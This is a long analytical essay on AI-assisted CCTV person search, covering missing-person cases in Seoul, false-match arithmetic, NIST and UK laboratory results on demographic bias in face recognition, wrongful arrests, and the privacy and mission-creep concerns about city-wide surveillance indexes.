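Phone location is the most precise method when it works. South Korea's communications regulator tests how well emergency services can locate a phone. Its 2025 results show average errors of 12.3 metres with satellite positioning, 17.1 with Wi-Fi and 22 with mobile masts (Shin Min-kyung (신), 2026, *제주 실종에 쏠린 눈…휴대폰으로 어디까지 찾을 수 있나*). The mast error is this low partly because phone companies now combine masts with the other two methods. With masts alone, the error could reach a kilometre in mountains and farmland. Satellite positioning is less accurate indoors and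 underground, which would have been a problem in an Anyang basement.

Locating a phone to within 22 metres makes a video search nearly unnecessary, because a circle of that radius contains, on average, less than one of Seoul's cameras. But South Korean law makes it hard to locate a missing adult's phone, because it treats the adult as someone who chose to leave. In September 2026 police proposed changing this and gaining access to missing adults' transit-card records, according to Seoul Shinmun's *성인 실종자도 아동처럼 위치·교통카드 추적한다…경찰, 광역 전담조직 추진* (2026).

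When a child goes missing, police start at the last sighting, collect video and question witnesses. If that fails, they can already request data on transit cards, payment cards and visits to doctors. Lee (이, 2026), in *[다시 만날 내일]수백 대 CCTV 일일이 보는 줄 알았는데…경찰이 실종아동 찾는 방법*, a guide to these steps, advises parents to take a full-length photo of their child before an outing so that they can describe the clothes exactly. That photo would also make a nearly ideal query for re-identification.

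Drones are most useful where there are few cameras. On 23 November 2026, a 71-year-old woman with dementia disappeared from a bus stop in Daegu while her husband fetched something from their car. The fire service sent out a drone and a ground team together and found her 23 minutes into the search, about a kilometre away, where a path starts up a mountain. Hong (홍, 2026), in *버스정류장서 사라진 치매 노인... ‘드론 수색’으로 산으로 올라가는 길목에서 극적 구조*, presents this as a success for the drone but does not say whether the drone or the ground team saw her first. Her husband had called quickly, and a kilometre is roughly as far as she could have walked.

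Plate readers can find a missing person who drives. *Sheriff's use automated license plate readers to locate 81-year-old man* (Reyes, 2026) describes a September 2026 search by deputies in San Bernardino County, California, for a man with dangerously high blood sugar. The deputies traced his car with plate readers, alerted neighbouring forces and located him. A plate is much easier to search for than a white hat, because no two cars should have the same plate, and the search required no images of pedestrians.

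These methods work better together. In the June case in Anyang, a phone gave the starting area and the software completed the search. Video search has few substitutes when a patient without a phone is on foot in a dense city and was reported missing late, but several other methods can replace it in the mountains or within minutes of someone leaving a bus stop.

### How a city could test its system

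Apart from Jeju's totals, the South Korean record consists of successes reported by the governments and police forces that run the systems. These operators have much more reason to announce a rescue than a search that found nobody. The success reported in June 2025 was the first after six months of AID, and the reports don't include the number of searches that had failed by then.

Seoul could find out fairly cheaply, because its districts adopted the system at different times. The police record when a report arrives and when they find the person. Comparing a district before and after adoption isn't enough, since searches may be getting faster everywhere for other reasons, so one subtracts the change in districts that still lacked the system:

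effect = (*T*after − *T*before) in districts with it − (*T*after − *T*before) in districts without it

Here *T* is the typical time from report to finding. If it fell from five hours to three in the districts with the software and from five to four in the others, the software would account for one hour of the two-hour improvement. One difficulty with this method is that other changes can also speed up searches. Mapo replaced 136 old or low-resolution cameras in the same year, so sharper pictures could explain faster searches there.

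A drill would directly measure how often a search misses the person on camera, which real cases cannot do. In June 2026 Gangseo, which has an estimated 9,000 elderly residents with dementia, arranged to simulate a patient's disappearance near a metro station and use its AI search to find them. Herald Business' *AI-based rapid missing-person search system to be deployed* describes plans to film the exercise for public education. With little extra effort, a district could have twenty volunteers walk different routes and assign half of the searches to the software and half to staff working by hand. Because the organisers would know where every volunteer went, they could count the cameras on which each method missed them.

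### Lists of the missing after disasters

After a disaster, the authorities often have to work out who is missing before they can look for anyone. The first list is usually far too long, because relatives report everyone they can't reach, sometimes twice under different spellings. When an apartment block in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021, the number of people unaccounted for rose to about 160, but the death toll was 98. After fire destroyed much of Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, the authorities at one point had more than 1,000 names. Sixteen days after the fire they published a checked list of 388, and within a day more than 100 of those people were found to be safe. The final death toll was 102.

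Person search could shorten such a list by finding people on video recorded after the disaster, at a shelter or a petrol station on the road out. But errors are more dangerous here than in an ordinary search. A false match in Anyang would have sent officers to the wrong place for a while, whereas after a fire it could lead officials to cross off the name of someone still lying in the ruins. If software compared the faces of 10,000 evacuees with a list of 388 people, at a false match rate of one in a million, it would produce about four false matches. Officials should therefore phone each person matched on video and remove the name only if that person answers.

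Cameras may also fail when they would help most. Street cameras need power and a network connection, and the Lahaina area lost both electricity and mobile service during the fire. Video that reached a server elsewhere before the failure can still show who was in a street and which way they went, but video stored in the camera or a nearby shop may burn. Drones don't depend on local power lines and can search where there is no camera network, such as at sea. Jeju used them to look for missing people after the fishing boat Geumseongho sank (smartcity.go.kr, 2024).

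If a building collapsed, cameras at the entrance could help rescuers quickly estimate how many people were inside without identifying anyone. The cameras would count everyone who went in and subtract everyone who came out. Small errors add up over a day, so the count would need resetting at night, but even with a rough figure, rescuers would know whether to expect five people or fifty.

### Searching for an attacker

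During an attack, cameras can show commanders the scene before anyone reaches it. In 2020, Seoul's city government agreed to connect its camera centre to the situation room of the Capital Defense Command, the army unit that protects the city (Jo, *“Strengthening Seoul Security" ... CCTV Integrated Platform Linked with Capital Defense Command*). The soldiers would get live pictures, which are more useful in the first minutes than a search.

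Searching becomes important once the attacker has fled. After the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, investigators went through video from spectators and shops by eye and picked out two men with backpacks. The FBI published their pictures three days after the bombing. Face recognition failed to identify either man, although both had photos in official records. Police found the men, who were brothers, after they hijacked a car. The driver escaped, and officers traced the car through the phone he had left in it. One brother died that night after a gunfight with police. A resident found the other hiding in a boat in his back garden.

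Current software would have done much of the first stage faster, since a text query can search for a man in a white cap with a backpack. The second stage has changed less. When a gunman killed a health-insurance executive in Manhattan in December 2024, detectives reconstructed much of the suspect's route from video and obtained a picture of his uncovered face from a hostel. By then he had left New York. Five days after the shooting, staff at a restaurant in Pennsylvania called the police about a customer who looked like the man in the picture.

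In both cases the cameras provided a picture, and then a phone signal or a member of the public led police to the person. The Scottsdale search in 2024 went faster because the attacker was in a car with a known plate and stayed in an area with many plate readers and cameras.

While investigators in Boston spent days working through the video, internet users searched published photos for suspicious-looking spectators and accused several people who had nothing to do with the bombing. The FBI released its pictures of the suspects partly to stop this.

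## False matches and unequal error rates

Suppose police search 1,000,000 stored sightings for one missing woman, using software with a false match rate of one in a thousand. She appears in 20 of the sightings. The software reports 16 of those and about 1,000 sightings of other people, so only 1.6% of the results are right. If police know roughly where she was and search only the 10,000 sightings nearest that place, and all 20 of hers are among them, the software reports about 10 sightings of other people, and 62% of the results are right. The software's error rates are the same in both searches, but the second includes fewer people it could mistake for her.

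If the gallery holds *N* sightings, of which *n* show the person, and the software catches a share *h* of those at a false match rate *f*, then

share of results that are right = (*h* × *n*) / (*h* × *n* + *f* × (*N* − *n*))

An operator who spends ten seconds on each result needs almost three hours for the first search and about four minutes for the second.

Police could instead raise the threshold until the city-wide search also reported only about 10 strangers, but the search might then find 12 of the woman's sightings instead of 16. Narrowing the area loses none of them, provided she stayed in it. If she left the area by bus, every result near her home would show a stranger, and the page of results would look much the same as if she had stayed.

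### The same sum for London's live searches

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 295 operations between 6 January and 16 October. The rows add up to roughly 4.6 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts.

| Search | Gallery or crowd | Right results | False results | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, one woman | 1,000,000 sightings | 16 | about 1,000 | 1.6% |
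| Near her last known place | 10,000 sightings | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| London live search, 2026 | 4.6 million faces | 2,861 | 17 | 99.4% |

About 50 of the alerts that the force counts as true are marked unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, nearly 98% of the alerts would be right.

London does so much better for two reasons. First, the people it looks for are more common. About one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert, whereas the missing woman accounts for one sighting in 50,000. Second, its threshold for a match is very strict. The watchlist usually held 17,000 to 19,000 people, so the software made some 80 billion comparisons, and about one in five billion produced a false alert. South East Londoner calculates from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, although the 2020 figure is based on only eight alerts.

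Live facial recognition (LFR) finds almost nobody where wanted people are rare. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police's trial at London stations still had not led directly to an arrest after more than 500,000 face scans and £320,000 in spending.

The strict threshold also makes the software miss some wanted people. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, had volunteers whose photos were on a watchlist walk past the Metropolitan Police's cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised them 89% of the time. The force now uses 0.64, so the software probably misses a few more.

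A search for one missing person doesn't need such a strict setting. With a single name on the list, the false match rate could be a thousand times higher and the software would still raise only about one false alert in the nine months. The force lists "Missing Person Hotspots" among its purposes for live search, but it recorded these operations as crime hotspots or events.

### Why some groups get more errors

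Misses depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes two ways poor photography can affect one group more than another. Too little light underexposes dark skin and too much washes out fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. A street camera usually sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a dark-skinned man in front of a bright shop window may show up as little more than an outline.

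False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the photos are excellent. A model learns to tell apart the kinds of faces it sees often in training. If its training images include few West African women, it may give different West African women similar embeddings. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) offers some support for this explanation. Most algorithms made many false matches among East Asian faces, but several developed in China made few.

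A shared threshold then turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in errors. Suppose the scores of pairs of strangers within a group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the threshold at *T*, the group's false match rate is

*f* = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If *T* is four standard deviations above the mean for one group, about one pair of strangers in 32,000 will match. If another group's scores are higher by just one standard deviation, the rate is one in 740, or 43 times as high. With *T* only two standard deviations above the first group's mean, the second group's rate would be seven times as high. A stricter threshold therefore reduces everyone's false matches but can widen the ratio between groups.

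NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. This makes it hard to even out the errors by setting a separate threshold for each group.

### What NIST measured

The 2019 study tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots, visa and immigration photos, and pictures of travellers at the border. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On the immigration photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. They were also higher for women than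 for men, and higher for the oldest and youngest people than for the middle-aged.

The last finding matters most in searches for missing people, who are often old or very young. A search for an 85-year-old's face may return an unusually large number of other 85-year-olds.

*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's summary that Black women had more false positives in one-to-many searches, and that the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. But with some highly accurate algorithms, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives.

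NIST's figures from December 2025 come from a test designed for one-to-many search. NIST searches a gallery of 727,975 border photos of about 350,000 adults, using 858,098 good-quality photos from immigration applications, and reports errors for men and women from four regions. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. NIST also highlights a rate for West African women that was 19 times the rate for Eastern European women, and an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

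These ratios partly reflect who is in the gallery. A false match is most likely with someone of the same sex and region, and the gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Correcting roughly for group size lowers the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50, so the two gaps are probably much closer than they look. NIST warns against applying its false positive table to other galleries, and a city's street footage would be a very different gallery.

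### What Britain's police database got wrong

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can compare it with custody photos in the Police National Database. UK forces used retrospective face search 252,798 times in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tests the software they used for these searches, made by the German company Cognitec.

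The test used photos of 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513. The table shows the results with a threshold. A "false result" is a search for someone absent from the gallery that still returned at least one person.

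| Threshold | Right person found | False result, white | False result, Asian | False result, Black | False result, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The pattern is what the bell curves predict. At a threshold of 0.70, the software falsely matched Black volunteers about four times as often as white volunteers, and at 0.80 more than a hundred times as often. At 0.90 it made no false matches, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men.

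The results for age seem to contradict NIST's. Volunteers aged 42 and over had the lowest rate of false results, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. But only about a quarter of the gallery was older than 40, so older volunteers had fewer people their own age to resemble. The test also included few very old people.

In this kind of search, a false match harms a stranger in the database rather than the person in the suspect's picture. The laboratory therefore estimated who would wrongly be the top result if suspects had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the false top results but are about 7% of arrests, while white men would be 29% of the false top results but are 69% of arrests. The real database probably has a much larger share of white men than the test gallery did, so the true imbalance may be smaller. But it also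 holds more than 19 million photos, about a hundred times as many as the gallery, so everyone would have more look-alikes in it.

Police chiefs knew about the bias in their facial recognition technology before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a higher match threshold gave them fewer suspects, and got it reversed. Briefly's extract of the investigation, published under the same title, adds that the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered the higher threshold and reversed the order a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, and its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical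 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The drop from 56% to 14% is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's table, where raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 loses only 2.4% of the right people. Most of the lost leads may have been false. Alternatively, real pictures of suspects may be far worse than the test photos, which had about 200 pixels between the eyes, so that true matches also score low. If the second explanation is the main one, the forces' complaint would be reasonable, but the table's high hit rates would be weak evidence of how well the search performs in ordinary police work.

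### Searches by clothing and description

Researchers know much less about unequal errors in searches that don't use the face than in face recognition. The standard datasets for text-based search consist mostly of people filmed in China, many of them on university campuses. A model can score well on them after training on few images of Sikh turbans, wheelchairs or streets where most people are Black, and the published scores average everyone together.

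In 2023, researchers at King's College London tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A search system that used such detectors to build its index would leave out a larger share of children than of adults.

Many text-based search models, including IRRA, start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. When OpenAI's researchers published CLIP in 2021, they had it label photos of faces, with "thief" and "suspicious person" among the possible labels. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. A portrait can't show that someone is a thief, so the labels must have come from associations in the training data. An operator who types "suspicious man" into software built on such a model will still get a ranked list, based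 partly on those associations.

Race can also enter through the words of the query. Suppose 100 people in black hoodies passed the cameras during the relevant hour, and ten of them were Black men. If a witness describes the attacker as a Black man in a black hoodie, adding "Black man" to the query cuts the list to ten people. This makes each result ten times as likely to be right. But the nine innocent people left on the list are all Black men, and if the witness got the attacker's race wrong, the attacker is no longer on the list.

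### Why reviewers accept the machine's look-alike

Police forces answer worries about false matches by saying that an officer checks each result. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the software has already picked out the strangers who are hardest to tell from the person sought. If only one stranger in 100,000 looked as much like the suspect as a particular match does, an officer who met such a person by chance would have good reason to be suspicious, but a database of 19 million photos would contain about 190 of them.

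Experiments confirm that people do badly at checking face recognition matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed people a passport photo beside candidates that software had selected from a large passport database. Participants had to decide whether any candidate was the same person, and they got more than half of the adult cases wrong. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, but patrol officers following up an alert rarely have that training.

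Reviewers also lean towards an answer that someone else has already given. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked several hundred volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some pairs came with a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, marking the faces as the same person or different people. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same".

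The shift was equally large whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted people's judgement less. Excessive trust in machines is therefore not the only problem. A second officer who knows a colleague has already confirmed the match can be influenced in the same way, so the second confirmation may add little evidence.

### Three arrests

In June 2021, Kimberlee Williams was with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identity and found warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone there had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the thief to a national email list of police and private investigators, and a member had run it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name.

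The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first case. Those counties therefore received a face recognition match as an identification that another force's investigation seemed to support. Detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler for the ACLU, reports that Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

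A man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked Dillon's photo from a line-up. Police used the match and the line-up to get a warrant and arrested him in August 2024, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Dillon sued the police in June 2026.

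Police also had evidence in Dillon's favour. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, and a plate-reader search had found no trace of Dillon's car near it. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, says officers left both facts out of the warrant application. The plate-reader result could have corrected the false match if the judge had been told about it.

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, had run a photo ID used by a bank fraudster through Clearview AI (A&E, 2026). Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, most of it in Tennessee (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that her bank records put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes.

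Yu and Wessler count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States since 2019. Most of those arrested were Black, although Williams is white. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software chose in a line-up, and a witness picked that person. The software chooses a face because it resembles the suspect, and the other people in the line-up usually look less like the suspect, so the witness's choice adds little independent evidence.

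In several cases, police should have been able to rule out the match by looking at the person. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant.

Fourteen is small compared with the likely number of searches, but it is almost certainly an undercount. An arrested person can complain about face recognition only after learning that police used it, and in Williams's case the detectives did not tell the court. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 14 without knowing how many searches police run and how many arrests follow.

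### Better software, and matches as leads

Defenders of face recognition reply that the best algorithms now treat groups almost equally, and there is good evidence for this. The laboratory also tested software from Idemia, which the UK government wants to use in a new national matching service. Over a wide range of thresholds, the software found every person who was in the gallery and returned no false results for any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

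Even with no errors in *n* independent searches, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the Idemia test, like the Cognitec one, had 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, the rate could be as high as about one in 1,300, and several times higher for a single group. The photos were also much clearer than most street video. Even so, Idemia's software is plainly much better than the Cognitec version at telling strangers apart.

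The reply also assumes that police use the best software. British police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST still finds gaps in error rates between groups in some algorithms, so police could still choose a poor one.

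Small absolute differences in error rates between groups are reassuring for a phone or a passport gate but not for a city-wide search. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false positive rates can be more than 100 times higher for one group than for another, but that the absolute differences in performance are often under 1%. Rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 differ by far less than 1%, yet among a million sightings the first produces one false match and the second produces 100.

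Unequal treatment can also arise even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) explains that a group collects more false positives the more often police search for its members. The watchlist's makeup also matters, because a passer-by can only match someone on it.

This complicates a dispute in London, where eight of the ten people whom the live system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and the software made no distinction by race, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If three in ten were Black, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time. In that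 case, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, though the cause could be the watchlist, the software or both.

The other common reply is that a match is only a lead, which an officer must check before acting on it. The rule is sound, and most of the American arrests would not have happened if police had followed it. But many forces already had such a rule or a warning on the software, and Williams's case shows how the warning that a match is only a lead can get dropped as the match passes from one person to the next. When Detroit settled a lawsuit over one of the arrests, it went further and barred its officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up.

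### The cost of each error in an emergency

In a search for a missing patient, the rule that a match is only a lead needs almost no enforcement. An officer approaches an old man on a bench, asks his name and finds that he is someone else. The mistake takes perhaps 20 minutes of the officer's time and briefly confuses the man, while ignoring a correct match could lead to the patient's death.

One can write this trade-off as a rule. If acting on a false match costs *C* and ignoring a true one costs *M*, it is worth acting when the probability that the match is right exceeds

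*C* / (*C* + *M*)

If missing a true sighting of the patient is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, officers should check any match with more than a 2% chance of being right. In the city-wide search for the missing woman, 1.6% of results were right, which is just below that threshold. Visiting every match would also be impossible, since 1,000 visits of 20 minutes would take more than 300 officer-hours. In the narrower search, 62% of results were right, so sending someone is clearly worthwhile.

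During an attack, *C* can be very large. On 22 July 2005, the day after four men tried to bomb London's transport system, police followed Jean Charles de Menezes from a block of flats they had linked to one of the suspects. Firearms officers shot dead de Menezes, an electrician who had nothing to do with the attempted bombings, on an underground train. No software was involved, but police had the same kind of evidence a search system would give them, a resemblance to a suspect and a connection to a place.

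Automated matches have also led to armed stops. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on a woman and four girls, the youngest aged six, and made several of them lie face down in a car park. Their car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city later agreed to pay the family $1.9 million. The plate reader had read the number correctly, so a more accurate reader would not have prevented the stop, but checking the make of the vehicle would have.

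If stopping an innocent person at gunpoint is twice as bad as losing sight of the attacker for a few minutes, officers need a match with at least a 67% chance of being right, so 62% isn't enough. If the attacker is about to kill again, *M* is much larger and the required probability falls. Instead of stopping the person at gunpoint, officers can follow them on other cameras or send someone to take a closer look, which lowers *C* and makes it reasonable to act on weaker matches.

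A false match in a live search can harm the person stopped even when no weapons are involved, and the amount of harm depends largely on what officers do after the alert. In February 2024, London's system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. Officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents, according to South East Londoner. The Metropolitan Police say that the system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and that officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

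Unequal miss rates also matter, particularly when the person sought wants to be found. At the strictest setting in the laboratory's Cognitec test, a missing Black man would have been 17 times as likely to go unrecognised as a missing Asian man. At a setting of 0.80, the software found about 99% of the men in both groups, but it also returned a false result in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. For a missing person's family, that is a very good trade-off.

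## Privacy when the search works as intended

Many critics would object to city-wide person search even if the software never picked out the wrong person and no officer ever broke the rules, because of its effects on people nobody is looking for.

### What remains when nothing goes wrong

A city's index has entries for everyone who passes a camera, and police suspect almost none of them of anything. Ferguson (2024) calls the government's indiscriminate gathering of personal information "rummaging." He traces the objection to eighteenth-century general warrants and writs of assistance. These let British officials search homes largely at their own discretion, which householders with nothing to hide had as much reason to resent as smugglers did.

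Rules that require suspicion before a search can miss this harm altogether. According to a piece on Ferguson's work in Jotwell, where law professors review new scholarship, police who search everyone at once may never have to justify searching anyone in particular.

Defenders can reply that an embedding is a few hundred numbers that almost always go unsearched. If harm requires someone to look, the index harms almost no one. Critics think the power to look is already a harm, just as a tenant whose landlord keeps a spare key depends on the landlord's good behaviour even if the landlord never comes in. Much of the dispute is about this disagreement, which testing the software cannot settle.

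The entries reveal far more together than one by one. Asia Economy's *Public CCTV '1.6 Million Units' Era* says that cameras film the average South Korean office worker about 100 times a day. Over 30 days that is 3,000 sightings, although many of the cameras are private and outside any city network. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to distinguish 95% of them from the rest.

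Repeated sightings can also show why someone goes to a place. Suppose a woman has a one in 20 chance of happening to pass the camera outside a mosque around midday on a given Friday. The chance of her doing so on eight Fridays out of ten is less than two in a billion. She may work next door, but an officer could make a good guess at her religion. The same reasoning applies to weekly visits to a cancer clinic, or to two people who keep arriving at a flat together.

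An index of face embeddings can link sightings of a person from one Friday to the next, but an index of clothing embeddings rarely can, because people change clothes. Hong Kong's system, which uses face recognition and whose records police may keep for up to 180 days, could therefore reveal much more about people's habits than a system that searches only by appearance over a few hours.

Ferguson's "time machine" is the ability to search video from days when police had no reason to watch someone. Officers on a stakeout have to choose their target in advance, but with stored video they can choose afterwards, so people in the street cannot know what will interest a later investigator or government. Avoiding the search is also difficult. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times article on software that can search video for a person who has changed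 clothes several times in a day. Changing clothes defeats an ordinary search by clothing, but this software lets police search for the changes themselves.

Levinson-Waldman's "friction" is the labour that following someone used to take. Watching one person round the clock requires at least three officers working eight-hour shifts, so watching all of Seoul's nine million residents would take 27 million. With an index, each extra search takes seconds, so saving labour is no longer a reason for police to drop weak cases. She told NPR that friction was a limit in addition to the legal grounds police should need, so it restrained them even where the rules were loose. In her 2017 article, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, she points out that cheap technology can reveal people's associations as well as their movements over long periods. But friction was a crude safeguard, because it slowed searches for lost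 patients as much as searches for protesters.

### Whether people behave differently

Critics also fear a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they know police can find them. The most direct survey evidence suggests that most people would not. For *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, surveyed a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales. It asked whether knowing that police were using live face recognition in an area would affect whether they went there. Two-thirds said no, 17% said they would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they might stay away.

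These are predictions about a hypothetical visit, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. The question also described a search that people know about. When software searches ordinary street cameras, passers-by see no sign of it, so it might deter fewer people, or it might make a few people uneasy wherever they go.

Street cameras change some behaviour. A 2019 review led by the criminologist Eric Piza pooled 40 years of evaluations and found about 13% less crime in areas with cameras than in comparable areas without them. A city that buys cameras to deter theft can't easily claim that they have no effect on lawful behaviour. That effect is probably smaller, though, because a shopper has far less to fear from a camera than a thief does.

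Protest in China is a harder test, because protesters there have good reason to fear the police. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to detect cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, and some protests seem to have moved a few hundred metres away. A city's camera density had no reliable effect on its total number of protests. But cities with face recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The paper argues that face recognition reduces protest by letting the authorities identify organisers and stop them early, rather than by deterring people from protesting. The cities that buy face recognition may also suppress protest in other ways.

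A human watcher seems to affect people more than a camera does. Research on China published by the Social Science Research Council found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where the state had more surveillance agents, but not where it had more cameras. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of a video camera, but less than in front of a human observer. The setting was medical, though, where people usually know they are on camera.

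Much of the other evidence concerns speech. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 2016 study of online speech by a professor at Wayne State University. People who knew of surveillance and thought it unjustified were less likely to speak out, even when the political climate was friendly. In a 2013 survey of American writers by the PEN American Center, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic. These results apply only loosely to street cameras, which mostly record where people go rather than what they say. More directly relevant is the account of a Brooklyn imam quoted by ASIS, who said members of his congregation told him they prayed at home because of the police camera outside the mosque. This is a single account, but it shows how a small average effect could hide a large effect on the people with most reason to worry.

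### How the purpose spreads

The ACLU of Maine argues that mass surveillance "always expands beyond the uses for which it is initially justified". In Seoul, surveillance is expanding in this way openly and without any evident breach of the rules.

In June 2023 the city's police commission described the search system as a way to find missing children and elderly people with dementia through existing crime-prevention cameras (smartcity.go.kr). Two months later, one district was building a platform to share its cameras in emergencies without separate requests, partly so that police could track fleeing suspects, according to Asia Economy's *Gangbuk-gu Shares 3,300 CCTV Videos with Seoul City, Fire Department, and Police*. The city now plans to extend the search to criminal investigations and incident response once all 25 districts have it, SmartCitiesWorld reports.

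The ability to search all the cameras at once is new, and the city justified it by the need to find missing people. Officials can fairly reply that the cameras were there to fight crime from the start, and The Korea Times (2025) reports that they helped identify 358 suspected drug offences in two years. But the search system will have reached every district on the strength of missing-person cases before its use against ordinary crime has faced the same scrutiny. Local ordinances govern the installation of such cameras, and experts quoted in Financial News' *Korean-style surveillance society?* (2025) want clear guidelines.

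The extension could make criminal investigation the system's main use. Police have used it about 400 times a year. Seoul recorded some 86,000 murders, robberies, thefts, assaults and sexual offences in 2023. If police ran a search for one in ten of them, they would make 8,600 searches a year, and searches for missing people would account for less than 5% of the system's use.

In 2018, Delhi authorities claimed that face recognition would help find missing children (Zalnieriute, 2024), and police there reported matching nearly 3,000 in four days. By December 2019, police were also using the technology to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister. In March 2020, the home minister told parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people involved in riots in the city.

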